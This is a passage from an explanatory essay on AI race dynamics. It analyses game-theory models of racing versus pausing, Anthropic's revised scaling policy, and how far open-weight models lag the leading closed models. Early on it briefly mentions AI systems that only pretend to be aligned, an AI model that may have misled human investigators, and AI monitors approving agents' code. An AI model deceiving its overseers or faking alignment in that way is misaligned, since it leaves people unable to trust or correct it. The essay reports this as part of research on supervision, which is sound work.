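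AI systems also seem to be poor judges of which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals in 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements and rated the proposals, and the test included only pairs on which they had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

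The test has only 92 pairs, so luck can easily shift a model's score by five points or more. It also measures agreement with human experts, who could be wrong. Even so, a low score matters, because Baig and colleagues consider this kind of judgment necessary for automating safety research, much of which is hard to verify.

The easier research may help with the harder kind. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay in Carlsmith's series, suggests using AI agents for experiments first, including experiments on how people can supervise AI systems and detect ones that only pretend to be aligned. Better supervision would then make it safer to give AI systems work that people find hard to check. This plan needs time between its steps, since people have to confirm that supervision works before they rely on it.

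Human attention could therefore become the scarce resource. Spending just one hour checking each of the 1,601 runs would take one person about 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to approve the agents' code, but METR's investigators had to worry that the OpenAI model helping them had misled them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at the organization Arcadia Impact, calls for better tools to inspect this research and judge whether its results are useful. Until people have such tools, AI can produce safety research much faster than anyone can check it, and checking it may be the most valuable use of a few extra months.

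## Does self-interest force rivals to race even when both fear disaster?

Extra time for safety work helps only if developers can take it, and many people think they can't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the argument that if we don't build superintelligence, someone else will, and that would be worse, so we can't stop even though we would like to. Bessent makes the same argument about countries, claiming that America cannot pause because China won't.

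Whether the argument works depends on what each side would do if it expected the other to stop. One way to check is to use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

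Racing is better for each country whatever its rival does. A country that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does little to help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if the other were certain to keep its own.

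Now suppose racing might cause a catastrophe that harms both countries equally, whoever is responsible. For illustration, each country loses 2 points whenever at least one of them races.

| What happens | Points without the shared loss | Points with the shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 |
| **Only this country races** | 4 | 2 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 0 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0 | −2 |

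Racing alone now brings 2 points, which is less than the 3 from holding back together. A country that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing then brings 0 points and holding back brings −2. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or trust game. Both holding back and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

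With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold back too. If the shared loss were 5 points instead of 2, a one-third chance would be enough. So the more both sides fear the catastrophe, the less they need to trust each other. But a country that is certain its rival will race should race too, however large the loss, because it will suffer the same loss either way.

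Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous for everyone, including the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing the payoffs in three steps. They first lower the value of racing together from 2 points to 1 because of the risks, but racing is still better whatever the rival does. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival that was falling behind could steal the leading model, sabotage the project or bomb the data center. Finally, they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could also make war less likely. Holding back becomes clearly better against a rival that holds back only after this last change.

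The trust game follows from fewer assumptions than the paper makes, because a country that races alone can also lose control of what it builds. That danger should lower the value of racing alone as well as the value of racing together.

Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in a trust game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

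Hassabis's answer is the more informative of the two. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so the two games differ in whether a player would still pause if it knew the others were pausing and it could get ahead by cheating. Hassabis indicated that he would, although that is easy to say when nobody expects the others to stop.

### How bad does the catastrophe have to be?

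In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the first formal model of such a race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to move faster by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can raise the chance of disaster, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other.

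*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds on that model but allows a catastrophe to be worse than a safe victory is good. Two states each choose to race or to "pause," and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Its system is certain to be safe if it paused, but only safe with probability s if it raced. Roussel and colleagues set s at 85%, leaving a 15% chance of catastrophe.

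A state gets 1 point for winning safely, 1 − W for losing to a safe winner, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

Racing also makes a state more likely to win. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where

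B = (1 − s) / σ

and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about four and a half times, so the racing state wins 82% of the time. The next table gives the average number of points for one of two equal states when the winner takes everything.

| What happens | Average points | If C = 1 | If C = 4 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
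| **Both pause** | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Only this state races** | 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| **Both race** | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

In the column for C = 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by racing whatever its rival does. At C = 4, they are in a trust game. At C = 10, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races.

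Two formulas give the exact boundaries. If P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a pausing rival when

C > W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival when

C > sW / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equal states, the boundaries are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call the range below 1.6 Preemption, because each state races to stop the other from winning. They call the range from 1.6 to 8.9 Trust and the range above 8.9, where both states pause, Safe Harmony.

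Cooperation becomes much easier as C rises within the Trust range. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 31% at C = 4 and 3% at C = 8. Persuading a government that catastrophe would be worse than it thought can therefore help even if it doesn't move the government into a different "world."

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. If C is higher, both pause. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how far apart the real competitors are.

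### What the "pause" in this model means

In this model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing superintelligence, but more slowly and safely. It wins half the time if an equally matched rival also pauses, and 18% of the time if the rival races. Roussel and colleagues present their results as support for a moratorium, but in their model some state always wins, and no state waits for a scientific consensus that it is safe to proceed.

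The boundary at 8.9 depends heavily on the assumption that a pausing state can still win. When both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, it falls to about 12%, because the pausing state sometimes wins. A state that greatly fears catastrophe will accept a lower chance of victory for that reduction. But if a pausing state halted completely and could never win, it would get −0.15C against a racing rival, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it raced. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so racing would be better no matter how high C was. There would be no Safe Harmony, although two states that trusted each other could still stop together.

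The assumption that a careful state's system will certainly be safe is also optimistic. If careful development were only somewhat safer than racing, pausing would achieve less.

The boundaries also depend on the other assumptions. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser kept some of the benefits, they would drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, as the median researcher's estimate of extinction risk might suggest, they would be about 2.9 and 5.2. The upper boundary falls from 8.9 to 5.2 in that case because B links speed to risk. A state that takes less risk also gains less speed, so its rival loses less by pausing.

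When the winner takes everything, C is how much worse catastrophe is than losing to the rival, divided by how much worse losing is than winning. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has a C of zero and should race. Bessent seems close to that view. A government that considers the gap between defeat and extinction five times as large as the gap between victory and defeat has a C of 5, and should pause if it thinks its rival is reasonably likely to pause too.

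Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are probably rising. They cite the 2023 open letter, polls showing public concern, and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Two of the paper's seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper's evidence shows that officials came to take the danger more seriously. It doesn't show how officials rank the danger against defeat by a rival, which is what C measures, because a government can fund a safety institute and still prefer a 15% risk of catastrophe to losing.

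Two papers from the research organization RAND find a similar shift. According to a summary by the finance researcher David Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) concludes that cooperation can be stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up during a race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

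### Choosing a speed instead of choosing once

Real developers can speed up or slow down at any time and respond when a rival does, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities, from zero up to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. While the more advanced firm's capabilities are above the threshold, there is some chance per unit of time, called the hazard, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever.

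Each firm earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's do. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Between the cutoffs, the firms may either race or pace, meaning they keep capabilities level with safety. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing no longer is.

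Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. Its own extra progress adds 10 percentage points to its annual profit growth and its rival's subtracts 5, for a net gain of 5. So if the hazard is below 5% a year, both firms race, because the extra growth outweighs the danger to their profits.

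If the hazard is above 5%, both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the whole 10 points and gets nothing back from the rival, so it will do this only if the hazard is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in the trust game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead races against a rival that always races, even though slowing down for a while would earn it only about 1.5% less.

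Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. Safety research therefore makes systems safer and also makes it more profitable for a company to wait for that research.

However, firms that have already gone far beyond the safety threshold may not stop, even when the hazard is high enough to support pacing. In this model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If the hazard is 8% a year and firms discount future profits at 15%, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within a little over two years. If it would take longer, they prefer to race, because pausing would mean giving up too much growth while still facing the danger. A late pause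 can therefore be harder to sustain for commercial as well as technical reasons.

The firms in this model care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Many of the people who run AI companies presumably do care about dying in a catastrophe, so the cutoffs may overstate how high the hazard has to be before firms slow down. But executives who think their own company is safe may greatly underestimate the hazard.

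### Rivals that can't see each other stop

Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races can build a lead during the delay, and keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

In the example above, with a hazard of 6% a year, pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than about two years. At 8%, the limit is about eight years, because a more dangerous race is a stronger deterrent. A six-month delay in detection would matter only if the hazard was barely above 5%. These limits shrink in proportion if everything in the example happens faster, so recursive self-improvement could make even short delays important.

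The calculation also treats hidden systems as harmless until a firm deploys them, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay. It is less clear whether anyone could verify a rival country's work this way.

Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a starker result because a firm in its model can never restart once it stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point, since each knows that the other will follow. If they find out only after a delay, a firm that stops alone falls behind its rival while the danger continues. Neither may then be willing to stop first, and they can race until disaster is certain.

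Trust matters as well as monitoring. Suppose two firms would both like to stop immediately, but each suspects that the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, they always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is weak, they are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can backfire when suspicion is moderate. A firm that expects to learn fairly soon whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a firm that stops first can then count on its rival to follow quickly.

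This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose how careful to be only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint. Learning that a rival is close behind still gives them a reason to cut corners. An agreement to share information would therefore help most if it showed whether each side was keeping its promises, and could do harm if it mainly showed who was winning.

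### When a larger catastrophe changes nothing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first appeared December 2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that players will race to deploy AGI no matter how terrible the catastrophe might be.

In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of a successful AGI, π the chance that it is aligned, D the damage that a misaligned one would do to each player, and I the leader's investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

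Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Both players suffer the same expected damage, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect." Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 80%, V is 5, D is 20 and I is 1. The leader expects to lose 1 point and the follower expects to lose 4, so each player would rather lead. If D doubles to 40, the leader's expected loss rises to 5 and the follower's to 8, so leading is still better by 3 points. Tan calls this the "suicide region" because players deploy a system even though they expect to lose from doing so.

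The suicide region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. With D at 20, deployment is worthwhile for its own sake only if V is above 6.25, but a player that fears being second will deploy once V passes 1.25. With D at 40, the first threshold rises to 11.25 and the second stays at 1.25. Tan concludes that smaller disasters, which many people hope will serve as warnings, would not slow the race.

The effect is worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI would be aligned with 80% probability and its rival's with only 70%. This adds 2 points to the player's incentive to deploy first when D is 20, and 4 points when D is 40. So the players who fear catastrophe most may be in the greatest hurry. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as leaders who have justified their part in the race by claiming to be safer than the alternative, though they can't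 all be the safest.

The algebra is correct, but the comparison omits the case where neither player deploys. The follower's payoff is what a player gets if it waits and its rival deploys anyway. If neither deploys, there is no catastrophe and no new investment, so each gets 0. In the example where V is 5 and D is 20, that is better than the leader's expected loss of 1.

Adding this possibility produces a familiar game. If both players rush to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, they lose 2.5 points on average.

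| What happens | Average points in Tan's example |
|---|---|
| **Neither player deploys** | 0 |
| **Only this player tries to deploy** | −1 |
| **Both players try to deploy** | −2.5 |
| **Only the rival tries to deploy** | −4 |

The players rank the outcomes as they would in the trust game. Each player should wait if it expects its rival to wait, and try to deploy first if it expects its rival to deploy. This is true of every case in the suicide region, because the region is defined as the cases in which deploying is worse than nobody deploying but better than letting the rival deploy.

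That also changes the meaning of Tan's result about larger catastrophes. When V is 8 and D is 20, a player would deploy even without a rival, because it expects a profit. When D rises to 40, it expects a loss, and only fear of its rival could make it deploy. The suicide region grows, as Tan says, but the added cases are ones where a player would previously have deployed however much it trusted its rival, and where trust could now stop it.

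### Would the rival really go ahead regardless?

The disagreement is more about what happens when one side holds back than about the size of the catastrophe. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues let the rival hold back too, and give a careful state some chance of winning safely. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm respond to the other's speed. If Roussel and colleagues instead assumed that the rival was certain to race and that a pausing state had no chance of winning, the shared loss would cancel out of the comparison between racing and pausing, as it does in Tan's model.

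Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing two stages. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, players have yet to decide whether to race, whereas in Tan's, a race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. The two stages do differ, but what matters is whether the rival's next move depends on one's own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together even in the middle of a race if the hazard is high enough and safety is not too far behind.

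Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since a country that races may convince its opponent that it has to race too. In 2025 they supported this by arguing that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and anyone could download many of the leading models. That argument is weaker after a year in which the heads of several AI companies complained that competition was pushing them too fast. But the same complaints suggest that at least some competitors would slow down if others did. A competitor determined to race regardless would have no reason to ask for a joint slowdown, except perhaps to trick the others into stopping.

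Governments could also reduce the need for trust by changing the payoffs. Tan proposes requiring developers to deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. Only the leader would pay, so the penalty would not cancel out. To eliminate the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice the damage the catastrophe would do to each player, which Tan admits nobody could afford if the damage were global ruin. Smaller deposits would still discourage some reckless launches.

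Sharing the benefits would weaken the motive to come first. In the example with D at 20, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the value of a successful AGI would be enough to eliminate the suicide region. The United States and China seem very unlikely to agree to that figure, or to believe each other's promises to pay. A smaller share would still help, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a less complete victory makes joint restraint possible at a lower C.

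Even Tan's players don't always have to race. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader can ignore the threat and weigh the full harm of a catastrophe when deciding what to do. But Tan warns that monitoring could have the opposite effect near the end of a race. A country that sees its rival about to succeed may launch its own unsafe system first because it thinks it has nothing to gain by waiting.

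## Would a pause by one side leave the race to less careful developers?

In most formal race models, rivals are equally careful, but people who oppose a unilateral pause usually think some developers are less careful than others. In their view, the developers most willing to stop are those who take the danger most seriously, so if only some stop, superintelligence will come from the developers who worry least about the danger.

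Someone can accept that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone and that researchers need more time, and still object that one company can't give them that time by stopping alone. Its rivals would carry on, and one of them would decide when to launch. Meanwhile, the company would lose the revenue and the advanced models that its safety research depends on. A country that stops alone has the same problem, and its rival may be a dictatorship.

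Although Amodei wants a slowdown, he warned in September 2026 that refusing to build AI might just leave it to authoritarian powers. Two months later, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Bessent likewise said that America cannot pause because China won't. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), US labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China.

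### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause even if other developers did not. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

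The company replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

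Competition was only part of the reason Anthropic changed its policy. In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. By the time a longer study finished, more powerful models were available. Some safeguards planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible." Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop without being able to meet the conditions for starting again.

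In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Such a promise is useful because its maker can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

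The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Conditional promises like these suit a trust game, but neither covers a careless rival close behind, the case the objection is about. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but rivals can't plan around this because the company may never do it.

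### How likely does the rival have to be to win?

The earlier 44% threshold, for a careful developer with a 10% risk, comes from a general rule. Let c be the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer launches now, r the chance if its less careful rival launches, and w the chance if the careful developer launches after a successful wait. If q is the chance that the rival finishes first during the pause, the risk from pausing is

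q × r + (1 − q) × w

This is lower than c when

q < (c − w) / (r − w)

The next table applies the rule to three invented cases.

| Illustration | Careful developer now (c) | Less careful rival (r) | Careful developer after a wait (w) | Pause if the rival's chance of finishing first is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Care and waiting help equally** | 30% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| **Waiting helps much more than care** | 95% | 98% | 50% | 94% |
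| **Care helps much more than waiting** | 5% | 50% | 2% | 6% |

In the first case, the careful developer is 20 percentage points safer than its rival, and waiting would make it another 20 points safer. Pausing therefore breaks even if the rival has a 50% chance of winning. In the second, care with today's methods removes only 3 points of risk, while a long wait removes 45. Who launches first then hardly matters, so even a small chance of completing the wait justifies pausing. In the third, care removes 45 points and a long wait removes 3, so the developer should pause only if it is almost certain to stay ahead.

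Yudkowsky and Soares's view of care is close to the one in the second row, while Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, is closer to the third. Even if both sides agreed that a rival had a 40% chance of finishing first during a pause, they would still disagree about pausing. Much of the argument about China or rival companies is therefore a disagreement about how much care helps.

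Developers are poor judges of how much safer they are than their rivals. Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, observed in October 2026 that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy the technology morally. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton, a former Anthropic researcher, says the company avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Benton also thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If the developer in the third row poses a 25% risk rather than the 5% it estimated, the threshold rises from 6% to 48%. If it is no safer than its rival, the threshold is 100%, and under this rule a pause that could make its own system safer cannot raise the risk.

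The rule also assumes that the careful developer will win if it keeps going. Suppose the rival would finish first 40% of the time anyway. With the third row's numbers, the risk from continuing is then

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

The careful developer's own 5% risk understates the risk everyone else faces, because the rival already had a 40% chance of finishing first. The pause now lowers the total risk only if that chance stays below about 44%, so it can add less than 4 percentage points. In the first row, the same change raises the threshold from 50% to 70%, so the pause can add up to 30 points. Someone who thinks care makes a huge difference still has a strong reason to keep going, though a weaker one than if the careful developer were certain to finish first by doing so.

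### A pause no longer than the lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can pause for a while and still finish first. The blogger Scott Alexander described this idea, the "surgical pause," in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), which summarized a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The pause would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and end just before the rival caught up. Alexander reasoned that if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last just under two years.

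The plan answers the objection by keeping q close to zero. In theory, one leading company could carry it out without anyone's permission, and Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is a version of it. But as Alexander acknowledged, nobody may know when dangerous AI is near or how big the lead is. Supporters therefore advise caution about both, which shortens the pause. If a company thinks it is three months ahead, could be wrong by a month, and needs two weeks to restart, it can safely stop for only about six weeks.

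Available measurements suggest that the leading developers are only a short time ahead. Their lead is easiest to measure over developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open-weight models and looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Epoch AI, a research group, has made a similar comparison of general ability, and Barry used Epoch's methods to compare hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

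| What the comparison measures | Follower | Lag behind the best public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| **General ability, December 3, 2026** (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| **General ability, December 3, 2026** (Raschka) | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |
| **General ability, average since January 2026** (Epoch AI) | The best open-weight models | 4 months |
| **Cyber ability, October 2026** (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months |

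The table only roughly shows the lead a pausing developer would have. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap between America and China could be longer. But the table leaves out the gaps between companies with closed models, and a company such as Anthropic would have to worry about OpenAI and Google before any open-weight developer.

Even seven months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who thinks many years are needed, argues that international coordination is probably necessary because the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long." So a surgical pause might be worthwhile but still leave most of the risk. Suppose a three-month pause lowers a developer's risk from 30% to 26%, but there is a 5% chance that the developer has misjudged its lead and a rival with a 50% risk launches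 first. The total risk would still be about 27%.

### Why the lead may be gone by then

A developer that plans to pause late is relying on a lead that it doesn't have yet. Past measurements give some reassurance, since the lag of major open-weight models has not steadily shrunk. In Raschka's data, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and 175 days for Ergo when it came out in December 2026. But these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how soon the follower will catch up.

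When progress accelerates, a rival can close a gap in much less time than the leader took to open it. Suppose the leader took 93 days to get from its rival's present level to its own, and the rival can now work twice as fast as the leader did then. If the leader stops, the rival needs only about 47 days to catch up. Recursive self-improvement could also widen the gap, if the leader keeps its best models to itself and uses them to build better ones. Nobody can say in advance which effect will be stronger.

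A rival could erase a lead overnight by stealing the leader's best model, and the pause would then give it time to improve the stolen copy. RAND describes a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, but considers it unattainable at present. A company planning a surgical pause while competing with a major government therefore can't count on protecting its lead.

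Anthropic tried something similar to a one-sided pause when it limited a model's release. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself from start to finish. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that China's Zhipu AI had released a model that also had strong cyberattack abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on safeguarded Claude models.

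Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so they have a stake in how the two companies compare. Both sides of the pause debate can still use the case. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders several months to repair software that attackers would otherwise have found easier to break into, but the less careful developer then caught up, as the objection predicts. Holding back the release worked because defenders had specific work to do and could finish much of it in a few months.

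### What happens to followers without a leader?

One reply to the objection is that trailing developers depend on the leader. They can read its research, hire its former staff, and train their own models on answers from the leader's models. The leader's successes also show them which expensive methods are worth trying. If the leader paused, its rivals would lose much of this help and slow down too.

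The help doesn't disappear immediately, because a follower can keep copying whatever the leader has already published. It loses its guide only when it catches up. Imagine a leader that is 12 months from superintelligence and a follower three months behind it:

- If the leader continues, superintelligence arrives in 12 months.
- If the leader stops and the follower can innovate just as quickly, it arrives in 15 months.
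- If the follower works at half speed once it has no one to copy, it needs three months to catch up and another 24 to finish. Superintelligence arrives in 27 months.

So the leader's pause gives the world an extra three or 15 months, depending on how well the follower can progress on its own. The careful developer, safety researchers elsewhere and governments can all use that time. A rival that launches after 27 months may therefore be less dangerous than it would have been after 12. The break-even rule doesn't account for this because it treats r as fixed.

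How much followers copy leaders is uncertain. Open-weight models have stayed roughly two to six months behind the frontier for more than two years, even as the frontier moved a long way. The gap could have stayed steady because followers learned from leaders, or because everyone benefited from the same growth in computing power. Even if followers do copy, a pause by one developer may do little to slow them when several are close together at the front. If Anthropic stopped, followers could copy OpenAI or Google instead.

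Rivals might even speed up. Alexander lists several warnings from Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate. The researchers least concerned about safety could take jobs, perhaps remotely, in countries that had not paused. Governments in those countries might invest heavily while they had a chance to get ahead, and illegal projects could rent foreign computers. These effects would raise both the rival's chance of winning and the danger of what it built. They threaten a pause by one company less than a pause by a whole country, since one company's researchers can already leave for a nearby competitor.

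### From an American pause to Chinese dominance

Amodei's objection concerns countries, and it includes more than the risk of losing control. He doesn't want an authoritarian state to have a superintelligence that works. The break-even rule can take this into account by counting a rival's success as a partial catastrophe. In the first illustration, the rival had a 50% risk. If lasting authoritarian rule is a quarter as bad as extinction, and a successful rival would be certain to impose it, its victory is as bad on average as a 62.5% chance of extinction:

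50% + 0.25 × 50% = 62.5%

The threshold for pausing then falls from 50% to 38%. A pause could still be justified if China is fairly unlikely to exploit it.

The calculation probably overstates the chance that a Chinese victory would end in domination. China would have to overtake the United States before Americans noticed and restarted development. It would then have to build a superintelligence it could control and use it to gain power over every other nuclear-armed state. The United States could also make catching up harder, for instance by refusing to export advanced chips. Alexander thinks this would slow China a little, but that China's own chips would eventually be good enough. He adds that harsher measures, such as sabotage, could lead to a wider conflict between great powers.

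Lifland proposes using a pause to find out what China would do. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Lifland accepts that the United States should not let China win but, unlike Bessent, does not assume how China would respond before negotiating.

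A trial pause would use up some of the lead, so its value depends on the chance of an agreement. Suppose that continuing carries a 30% risk and a negotiated slowdown would reduce it to 10%. If the talks failed, the United States would restart with a smaller lead and more pressure to hurry, at a risk of 35%. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%:

10% × 0.2 + 35% × 0.8 = 30%

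If a failed attempt raised the risk to 50% instead, the chance would have to be above 50%. So the length of the trial matters a great deal. A month of talks might preserve most of a three-month lead, but governments rarely settle arms agreements in a month. Restarting could also be harder than Lifland's plan suggests if, as Belrose argues in Alexander's summary, deciding when to end a pause would become a political fight with little connection to safety research.

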